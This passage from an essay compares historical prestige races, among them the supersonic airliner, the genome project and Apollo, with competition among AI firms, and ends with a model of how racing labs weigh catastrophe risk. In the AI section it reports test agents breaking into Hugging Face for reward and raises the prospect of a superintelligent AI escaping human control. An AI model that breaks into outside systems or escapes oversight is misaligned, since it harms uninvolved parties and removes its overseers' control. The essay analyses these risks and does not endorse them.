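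Congress took several votes to end the supersonic airliner programme. The Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding it in December 1970, but negotiators from the two chambers put the money back. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023), the House accepted their compromise and the Senate killed it two weeks later. A temporary measure kept work going until March 1971. On 18 March the House, which had supported the airliner the year before, voted 215 to 204 against it, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported.

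The deciding Senate vote, on 24 March, was on $134 million to continue work on two prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST* (1971). Nixon personally lobbied wavering senators but lost 51 to 46. Time's *How the SST Died* counted 17 Republicans who voted against him, more than a third of the party's senators.

In May the administration tried to revive the airliner, and the Senate rejected it by a wider margin, 58 to 37. The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reports that senators then voted 92 to 3 to pay manufacturers and airlines for ending the work. The payments were about $155 million, more than the Senate had refused in March, so stopping saved no money in the short run. It did avoid the later costs of finishing and testing the prototypes, and perhaps of helping to finance production.

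The cut ended the project because neither Boeing nor the airlines would finish it without the government's money. Washington had agreed to pay most of the development costs and had already spent the better part of a billion dollars. HistoryLink reports that 7,500 people lost their jobs, in a region already hurt by a slump in orders for ordinary airliners.

### Did the American exit slow the others?

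Nothing suggests that Britain, France or the Soviet Union slowed down because the United States had left the race. Both remaining aircraft had been flying for two years by then, and each still had a rival in the other. Concorde took almost five more years to enter service, but it still had to complete a long flight-test programme, and the production aircraft differed considerably from the prototypes.

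The American withdrawal came too late to be a good test of whether one competitor's exit leads the others to slow down. Boeing was so far behind that its airliner could not have affected who flew first. If Congress had refused the money in 1963, Britain might have found it easier to argue for cancelling Concorde in 1964, since fear of American competition was one of the arguments for building it. But the market would also have looked more attractive to the companies involved without an American rival.

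Concorde's buyers had more influence on how many aircraft the companies built. Two large American airlines, Pan American and TWA, gave up their options to buy the aircraft in January 1973, and other airlines followed. In July 1974, after Britain had again considered cancelling the project, the British and French governments agreed to complete only the 16 production aircraft they had already authorized. This limited further losses without breaking the treaty and left both countries with an airliner to show the world.

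### When withholding money worked

In the United States, the cuts that ended projects had three things in common. A single government provided most of the funding, the work would have stopped within months without new money, and the people voting no longer cared much about the prize. They had changed their minds about the supersonic airliner, and they lost interest in Apollo because the country had already won.

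Where one of these conditions was missing, money had less effect. Concorde was expensive and had many critics, but its two governments had made a commitment to each other. Congress could have stopped Apollo at any time before July 1969, but most of its members still wanted to win. The N1 ultimately depended on one government, but several ministries and rival designers influenced where the money went. The leadership continued the project without funding it properly.

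A handful of cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions affect one another. A high yearly cost, for example, gives voters a reason to ask whether they still want the prize. None of these cuts ended a race that was still undecided. Congress took the United States out of the race to build a supersonic airliner, but the Concorde and Tu-144 programs went on competing.

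## What calmed these races when money did not?

Some attempts to calm these races changed who would get the credit, or how much rivals could hide from each other, without changing the money involved. Bragg could order Watson and Crick to leave DNA to King's because he ran their laboratory. Nobody had such authority over both sides of the later races, so either the rivals had to agree or an outsider, such as a journal, had to change what they could win.

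### Daily release of genome data

In February 1996, two years before Celera existed, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. John Sulston and Robert Waterston proposed that the large laboratories put new sequence online every day, before anyone had written a paper about it. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied a nematode worm and had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work.

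The rules became known as the Bermuda Principles. In a draft written on a whiteboard, Sulston asked laboratories to release every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases, preferably daily, and to send finished sequence to the public databases at once. The softer official summary, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, calls for release "as soon as possible" and mentions daily release only in some centres.

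Supporters expected daily release to help coordinate the work and make broad patents on raw sequence harder to get. They also wanted to stop the big centres from exploiting the data before anyone else saw it. A laboratory that came across an important disease gene could no longer keep it secret while preparing a paper.

Craig Venter and Mark Adams, then at a non-profit institute, objected to making every laboratory release data that nobody had properly checked. Maynard Olson boycotted the meeting for similar reasons. Official reports called the endorsement unanimous, but Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust, who hosted the meeting, remembered dissent.

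The participants could not commit their governments. The German research ministry had promised a group of drug companies three months' privileged access to new data in return for funding a patenting and licensing agency. In March 1997 Francis Collins and Aristides Patrinos warned the ministry that a programme with such restrictions was not really part of the Human Genome Project. One German scientist, André Rosenthal, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish his data immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its human sequencing laboratories from the deal, giving up a commercial advantage mainly to keep German scientists in a famous project.

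Another rule, agreed in 1997, tied each laboratory's share of the work to the sequence it released. A laboratory could reserve a region of the genome for at most a year, and could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before.

Centres often fell short of the goal of daily release, and in 1997 some still released data only every three months. There is no sign that the policy slowed the work, and it probably prevented some duplicated effort. Its effect on quality is harder to judge, because early release let outsiders spot mistakes but also exposed them to more. The public project had other safeguards, including a limit of one error in 10,000 bases for most finished sequence. In *The Human Genome Project* (2003), Collins, Morgan and Patrinos describe an exercise in which two other centres checked randomly chosen files from each laboratory. These checks probably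 improved accuracy more than early release did.

### When only one side was open

The Bermuda Principles worked among laboratories that all released their data, but Celera had not committed to them. It could download the public sequence every day while keeping its own private. Celera had said it would release data every three months, but never did. The public laboratories gave up any private lead and helped their rival fill gaps in its sequence, although the free data also made Celera's subscriptions harder to sell.

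Mark Guyer, an NHGRI official, claimed that releasing sequence data daily had removed any resemblance to a competition (Moore 2001, *The genome has landed*). This is hard to believe, given that the project had brought its draft forward by eighteen months. Anyone could see how much the public laboratories had sequenced, but the credit for finishing first was still available.

The rivalry with Celera made the Bermuda Principles more important. When Congress asked in June 1998 whether the public project was still worth funding, Collins cited the daily release of its data as a reason to continue. Waterston later doubted that the Principles would have had the same impact without Celera.

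Early release also gave other people a new way to scoop a laboratory, by analysing its data and publishing first. In 2000 NHGRI responded by reserving the first broad analyses for the scientists who had produced the data, while letting anyone publish on individual genes. Participants at a 2003 meeting in Florida asked users to acknowledge the producers, but relied mostly on peer pressure to enforce this.

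### The tie of June 2000

Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall that many serious attempts to get the public project and Celera to collaborate all failed. The main obstacle was access to the data. Representatives of the two sides discussed merging their data in December 1999. According to the public side, Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for up to five years. In early March 2000 the Wellcome Trust released a letter setting out the disagreement, and the talks collapsed in public.

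The White House then pressed for a settlement. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* connects this pressure with the approaching presidential election. Patrinos was well placed to mediate because he helped lead the public project but had been sceptical of nightly data release. In 1998 he had also considered a joint project with Celera, which came to nothing after the Wellcome Trust found out. In May 2000 he invited Collins and Venter to his home for pizza and beer. Over several meetings, the two agreed to announce their drafts together and publish at the same time, but not to combine their data.

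On 26 June, Collins and Venter stood beside Bill Clinton at the White House, and Tony Blair joined from London. The White House's *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000) credited both sides with an initial sequencing of the genome.

The agreed tie settled who would get public credit for the draft, but it came too late to slow the sequencing. It may have improved the papers a little, because neither side could gain by publishing a few weeks before the other. But nobody knows when either would have published without the agreement.

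The argument over access continued. *Science* agreed to publish Celera's paper and let the company keep the data on its own website, and the public project sent its paper to *Nature*. The two papers appeared a day apart in February 2001. By then the truce that the joint announcement produced had broken down, in less than eight months. Moore reports that Venter accused the public project of wasting money and producing uneven results, while Sulston told a packed press conference that Celera's assembly had fallen far short of what the company had hoped for.

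### Kennedy's offer to share the Moon

Kennedy proposed sharing a much larger prize before anyone had won it. On 20 September 1963, two days after telling Webb that the space programme looked like a stunt, he asked the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and suggested a joint expedition. He had raised the idea privately with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no, then said "Why not?", and then said that disarmament had to come first.

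According to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, the speechwriter Arthur Schlesinger put the proposal into an early draft without much forethought. But it fitted Kennedy's effort to improve relations after the Cuban missile crisis, an effort that had already produced a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

Congress had received no warning of Kennedy's proposal for a joint moon landing, and many members had supported Apollo because they wanted to beat the Soviet Union. By making the race look less important, Kennedy had endangered Apollo's funding. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, told his staff he would as soon cooperate with a rattlesnake. Another House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion, below the $5.1 billion that Congress eventually granted. In December, Congress barred NASA from spending its appropriation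 on a joint landing without congressional consent.

Kennedy persisted anyway, and on 12 November he signed National Security Action Memorandum 271, which put Webb in charge of developing specific proposals for cooperation with the Soviet Union in space, including on lunar landings. Kennedy died ten days later. NASA sent Johnson its report at the end of January 1964, with a warning that space technology was closely related to military technology.

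The Soviet government never publicly accepted Kennedy's offer of a joint lunar mission. Shortly before his speech, the Soviet scientist Anatoly Blagonravov had written to NASA that talks about a crewed landing should begin once both countries had landed instruments on the Moon. Neither did so until 1966. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father had been receptive, and in Sietzen's *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (1997) he said that his father had decided in early November to accept. The claim about that decision rests on Sergei's memory alone, more than thirty years later. According to Sergei, Khrushchev had no personal relationship with Johnson to build on after Kennedy's death, and the Soviet rocket forces strongly opposed cooperation. In August 1964 the Soviet Union committed to its own landing.

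The offer slowed neither programme, but a real joint mission would probably have slowed both. Schlesinger expected it to save both countries money, but Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, concluded in early 1964 that combining American and Soviet equipment would cost more and delay the landing well into the 1970s. Frye also noted that the Soviets could learn much from American trade journals, while the United States knew little about what the Soviets could contribute. He thought it possible but unlikely that Soviet leaders would use negotiations to delay Apollo while pressing ahead alone. An agreement to share the credit would have required enough openness for each side to check that the other was not still racing.

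### A joint flight after the race

The two countries flew together once the race was over. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed an agreement for a joint mission, and on 17 July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz in orbit. Thomas Stafford shook hands with Aleksei Leonov, who had flown on Voskhod 2, and the crews visited each other's craft over two days.

Prestige still affected the engineering. The two sides developed a docking mechanism in which either spacecraft could take the active role, so neither country had to appear as the passive partner. They also built an airlock module, because Apollo used low-pressure oxygen and Soyuz used ordinary air.

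Cooperation allowed some of the scrutiny that secrecy had prevented. American engineers questioned their Soviet counterparts about past failures, including the loss of three cosmonauts in 1971 when their cabin lost its air. The Soviets also flew a crewed rehearsal in December 1974. Political pressure remained, but neither side could gain by docking before the other.

Apollo-Soyuz was much easier to accept than Kennedy's proposal because neither country had to give up a chance of winning the Moon race. It was as much a result of better relations as a cause of them, and it didn't lead to regular joint flights. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

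### Protection for scientists who come second

Some journals have tried to calm scientific races by changing what the loser receives. Hill and Stein found that most of the citation penalty for being scooped comes from journal placement, so journals have considerable influence over it.

The biology journal eLife promised not to penalize a paper because a rival had published something similar a few weeks or months earlier. Marder (2017), in *Scientific Publishing*, explained that fear of being scooped led some researchers to publish before running all the necessary controls. More rival laboratories were also choosing to submit their papers to eLife together.

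PLOS Biology's editorial *The importance of being second* (2018) set a more precise rule, giving scooped authors six months after the first paper is published or posted as a preprint to submit their own. The editors argue that two groups who reach the same result independently provide better evidence than one. According to PLOS Biology's *Journal Information*, the second paper must be at least as rigorous as the first, which discourages people from rushing out an imitation. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021).

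The geneticist Jacob Corn was an early beneficiary of the policy, as he describes in *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* (Kim and Corn, 2018). His group had finished writing a paper on gene editing when Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory published similar conclusions. Corn expected the work to go unpublished, but he submitted it to PLOS Biology three days later, and the journal accepted it. The policy helped get the finished paper published but could not have made it more careful, since Corn's group ran no further experiments in response to Kim's.

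Protection can improve quality only if it affects scientists before they know whether they will win. As a rough estimate from the earlier worked example, if every journal treated the winning and losing papers alike, leaving only the 4% citation penalty that remains after accounting for the journal, the best time to publish would move from 14.8 months to 17.3, and quality would rise from 0.77 to 0.82. Scientists would also have to believe the protection works, and they greatly overestimate the present penalty. A six-month window would not protect against a rival who was more than six months ahead.

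In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Leonid Tiokhin describes a simulation that points in the same direction. In it, scientists choose how much data to collect, and later generations copy the most successful. Larger studies are more reliable but take longer, so rewarding priority favours small ones. Protecting scooped papers reduced this effect, as did raising the fixed cost of starting each study, which penalized scientists who ran many quick ones. One reviewer called the main results a bit inevitable given the model's assumptions, which is a fair reason not to treat them as independent evidence.

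There is little evidence from real laboratories. In a later post, also called *The importance of being second*, PLOS praises the scooped papers its editors have handled as thorough and of high quality, but gives no figures. Nobody seems to have measured whether scientists now take longer or run more checks because of these policies. Such a study would be difficult, because a team may still have to race for a place in a journal without such a policy.

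## How closely does the competition in AI resemble these races?

AI developers compete for customers, investors, staff and credit at once, so none of the earlier races matches theirs closely. Celera is the closest match, because it had a product to sell and also wanted credit for sequencing the human genome first. But AI companies earn far more than Celera did, and their haste can harm people outside the race.

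| | DNA structure | Human genome | Moon landing | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | A public funder | Governments, a charity and Celera's investors | Taxpayers | Mostly investors and customers |
| Commercial prize | None | Subscriptions and some patents | None for the two governments | Very large |
| Finish line | A correct model | A draft, then a finished sequence | A crew on the Moon and safely back | None agreed |
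| Who bears the harm of haste | Rival scientists | Users of the data | Mainly the crews | Users and outsiders |
| Repair afterwards | Quick | Mostly possible | Possible for machines, not for deaths | Usually possible, but perhaps not for the worst failures |

### Money, finish lines and harm

Celera's investors bet on a market that barely existed. In the second half of 2000, the company lost $2.86 from operations for every dollar of revenue. According to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter, with an adjusted operating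 loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

Revenues like these rule out the idea that AI companies race purely for prestige. They don't show that prestige is unimportant, because a company also needs money to stay in the race. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs rapid growth, new investment or both. Even a developer that cared only about prestige would have to seek customers on this scale, and its accounts would look much the same.

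The competition in AI also lacks a finish line. Many companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. But there is no accepted test for deciding who built it first. Congress lost interest in Apollo once the United States had won, and it is hard to see what would bring a similar end to the competition in AI. Companies instead pursue one smaller first after another. Each contest should be less frantic because losing it does little harm, but the competition as a whole continues.

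Haste is more likely to harm outsiders in AI than it was in the earlier races. Apollo and Soyuz crews knew they were taking risks, though not always which ones. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had not agreed to take part in the test. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigation of this incident as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of reward.

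Most defects in AI models are easier to repair than a poor protein structure, since a developer can correct a model or withdraw it and release a better one. In this respect an early release resembles the public project's working draft of the genome. But a developer can't recall a model that other people have already downloaded. Rendall and colleagues also argue that if an AI far more capable than people escaped human control, nobody could stop it. They accept that it is uncertain whether such a system would have harmful goals. But while NASA and the Soviet programme each got to redesign their spacecraft after a fatal accident, developers who lost control of such a system might not get a second attempt.

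### The Olympiad announcements

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each reported that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students from more than 100 countries. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Because the scores were equal, the companies could disagree only about who had announced first and whose result was official.

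OpenAI announced its model's Olympiad result on Saturday 19 July. The company had not entered the competition, and three former medallists graded the model's answers. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, after the Olympiad's coordinators had certified its score (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave different accounts of how long the organizers had asked them to wait before announcing their results. Willison quotes both in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said his company had respected a request that all AI laboratories wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company to wait only until after the award ceremony, and it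 had done so. About two months earlier, the organizers had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest that used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. Brown said OpenAI had not known about the organizers' informal test with Google, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*.

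Harmonic, another AI company that took part, said the board had asked participants to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI was not a participant, so both accounts could be largely true. But *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that an Olympiad coordinator disputed Brown's version. It also reports that OpenAI's post led Google DeepMind to bring its own announcement forward.

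The rivalry moved Google's announcement up by about a week. It can't have sped up the research at that point, since both models had already done the problems. OpenAI gave up official grading, much as Watson and Crick published without peer review, and nobody seems to have found an error in its score.

Neither company could sell these models yet, and OpenAI expected to wait many months before releasing anything similar. The immediate reward was credit, which can also help a company raise money. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer recalled that OpenAI's slides already mentioned Olympiad gold when it pitched to the investment firm in 2021.

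### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

A disagreement in the autumn of 2026 was closer to the old quarrels over priority. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 agents, each a copy of the model working through a task on its own, had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They narrowed over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) down to 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20.

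One system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, sits beside a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. In Anthropic's laboratory, human scientists found that infected bacteria copied the array into short RNA molecules. Nobody knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes.

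Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models in its research for the past three. The team had not published its findings. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a Turkish summary of New York Times reporting, adds that he worried his team's material might have helped train later versions of Claude.

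Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" implied. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biologists had no access to such records.

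By the customs of science, Anthropic has a fairly strong claim to priority because it published first. If Mestre's account is correct, he was scooped. Outsiders cannot check that account against his unpublished work, and they cannot easily check what went into Claude's training. By contrast, Watson later described how he and Crick had obtained the figures from King's during the race for the double helix.

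The argument about human guidance may matter more to Anthropic's prestige. Since nobody knows what the enzymes do, much of the public interest was in who or what had found them. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. But Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Experts can write a short prompt and leave the agents alone, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's account, but it makes it harder to tell how much the experts' choice of where to look contributed.

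Anthropic posted its preprint on 11 October, 18 days after the announcement. Announcing a result before posting the paper favours publicity over checking, although there is no evidence that Anthropic was hurrying to beat a rival. The episode also shows a difficulty that will probably recur, because scientists now give AI companies their unpublished ideas and some of those companies have begun to compete for discoveries themselves. Celera's parent similarly sold sequencing machines to Celera's competitors, but those competitors published their data daily anyway.

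### Has AI become a national prestige race?

China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Barnhart noted in 2022 that the United States had not responded with a comparable national effort, and suggested this might be partly because there had been no "Sputnik moment". That would be a Chinese achievement so visible and easily understood that it put American leadership in doubt. If one came, Barnhart expected American policymakers to favour dramatic projects that would show the world who was ahead.

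The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to providing such a moment in January 2025. On 20 January it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and its reported training costs were very low. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record for one company in one day. The many people who could not judge the model could still understand the fall in Nvidia's share price. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Donald Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

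The American government then talked much as it had after Sputnik. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, compared the contest to the space race. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, in an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. But the government started no programme comparable to Apollo, and companies paid for most of the growth in AI.

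Several of the American measures also began too early to be a response to DeepSeek's success. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI in 2024. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January 2025, and Trump ordered the Action Plan two days later. Both came before Nvidia's shares fell. Unlike Sputnik, DeepSeek did not push a reluctant government into a race, though it may have strengthened an existing policy.

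The mathematical results of 2026 are more impressive than R1 but harder for most people to appreciate. The forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, in a wave of AI results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, came in November. Non-experts can understand that AI solved a famous problem, even if they can't follow the proof.

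These results do not seem to have set off a contest between governments to prove more theorems. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three main proposals in Congress in early December. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and countries do not usually respond that way to a feat they envy. But this is only a weak test of Barnhart's theory. The strongest public models are American, and a leading state has little reason to respond to its own companies' success. The theory would predict a response from China, and a national project would take longer than a few months to appear.

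Security explains some American policy better than prestige does. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Denying a rival chips wins little admiration, but it makes sense for a government that fears the rival's military power. Rendall and colleagues describe a belief that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, which nobody expected of the first country to land on the Moon. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities. China's public target for 2030 fits that judgement, because a country can seek prestige and economic growth from AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

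Barnhart's prediction has therefore come partly true. Talk of national standing is widespread, and the United States has started at least one conspicuous scientific project. But no large, publicly funded contest to perform impressive feats has appeared, perhaps because private companies were already performing them.

### The calls for a common slowdown

In 2026, some competitors asked for a slower race. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who opposed a general pause, proposed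 outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Companies that call for the government to hold them back may have motives other than being first, but a leading company can also keep its position in a slowdown that applies to everyone. If everyone waits 90 days, the order stays the same, and according to Barnhart's theory, leaders prefer to leave things as they are. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation for their own benefit. Companies that really feared an accident would make the same proposal, so we can't tell from the calls alone which motive is stronger.

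The AI companies seem to doubt that they can slow down separately. Anthropic and its rivals kept releasing stronger models, much as Kennedy kept Apollo going while proposing a joint Moon mission with the Soviet Union. Lawrence Bragg could stop Watson and Crick's work on DNA because he ran their laboratory, but he had no authority over Linus Pauling at Caltech. The AI companies are in effect asking for someone with authority over all the laboratories.

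### Is it a race at all?

Some writers think the comparison with races is a mistake. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity, cars and computers had no decisive winner. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has a somewhat worse version.

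Alexander makes an exception for AI that improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. He was sceptical of this when he wrote, because computing power limited progress. The possibility now seems less remote, as Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering, and think we are arguably seeing an early stage of self-improvement. This is still far from a system that can outpace every rival almost immediately.

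If Alexander is right, governments have less reason to fear coming second, but companies and scientists can still race for credit. Watson and Crick hurried to find the structure of DNA even though the discovery would give Cambridge no lasting advantage. Any laboratory could use the structure as soon as *Nature* had printed it.

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl raise a different objection in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). They describe two races in which the United States had no serious opponent. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but in 1961 American intelligence counted only four Soviet ones, while the United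 States had about forty.

Belfield's longer essay, *Are you really in a race?*, suggests that these fears brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the development and stockpiling of long-range missiles by around five years. Five years looks too high for development. The United States first successfully tested such a missile in November 1958, only a year after the Gaither Report warned of a missile gap, so most of the work must have begun before the warning. The fear probably had more effect on how many missiles the country built.

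These cases are a good reason to check whether a rival is really racing, but they also show that a mistaken belief that it is racing is enough to make people rush. NASA was racing to the Moon before the Soviet Union had committed to a landing. If American companies and officials believe that China is racing to superintelligence, they may cut corners even if Rendall and colleagues are right that it is not.

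Such mistakes may be especially likely with AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that other countries might then spend heavily to match abilities that don't exist. Better intelligence would help, but it would not always be reassuring. In his essay, Belfield acknowledges that American officials also made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

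## What would a tax on profits do when part of the prize is prestige?

AI companies race for money and prestige, but a government can tax only the money. A tax on their profits could slow them by making winning less attractive and by leaving them less money for chips, staff and tests.

A tax can reduce the prize without directly reducing the money companies have to compete for it, or the reverse. A tax that the winner pays years from now takes nothing directly from today's budgets, while a tax on today's revenue takes money from eventual winners and losers alike. But a tax on future profits can still reduce today's budgets, because investors put in money now in the hope of profits later. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, so a profits tax would currently take little from them directly and would affect their funding mainly by discouraging investors.

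In the earlier worked example, the size of the prize cancelled out of the choice of when to publish, which is one reason to doubt the reward channel. Gan's model of AI competition adds the risk of a catastrophe and can show when the size of the prize no longer cancels out.

### The racing hurdle

Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research, whose share is fixed at 5%. A lab that puts less into capability research reaches the more advanced AI later, but its safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous models exist. A year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Delay also keeps a risky model in use for more months, so it helps only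 if what the researchers learn reduces the risk by more than those extra months add.

A catastrophe at any of the N labs destroys them all. If there is none, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Labs mark down later rewards at a monthly rate r. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps, since each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the danger by at least

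Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π / (Π + NB)

This is the racing hurdle, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain.

Gan uses three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and a prize three times the value of one lab's business, B. If B is 1, each lab expects to gain 2, its business plus a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 3. A month's head start raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of its expected gain. Arriving a month sooner is worth another 0.25%. The lab weighs this 2.75% against only the danger from its own work, which is a third of the total. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay is worth at least three times as much, or 8.25%, across the industry. When the risk of catastrophe is 75%, a delay worth that much lowers the risk by about two percentage points.

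A rule that set one pace for every lab would have a hurdle of only r, or 0.25%. Some lab would win the prize at any pace, and the rule would account for all the danger.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
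| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario, and nobody has measured them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. That choice determines only the product of κ and π, so the size of the prize relative to the business is a separate assumption.

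The results depend most on the level of danger. With a 25% risk at full speed, the racing hurdle is 1.7%, and ending the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the main scenario. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and indifference to the danger that each lab creates for the others are enough in the model to push labs past 50% research, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed race. If the danger is that low, the labs would still race if the prize were abolished.

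### What slows the labs without a tax

Voluntary restraint by one lab does little in this model. If one of the three labs slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

Open publication does much more. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would move the whole industry, so each would have reason to count all of the danger. The hurdle would drop to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. Gan warns that real publication comes with delays, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

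Immediate publication would end the commercial head start, but labs could still race for credit, as the Human Genome Project did even though it released its data daily.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the commitments as voluntary.

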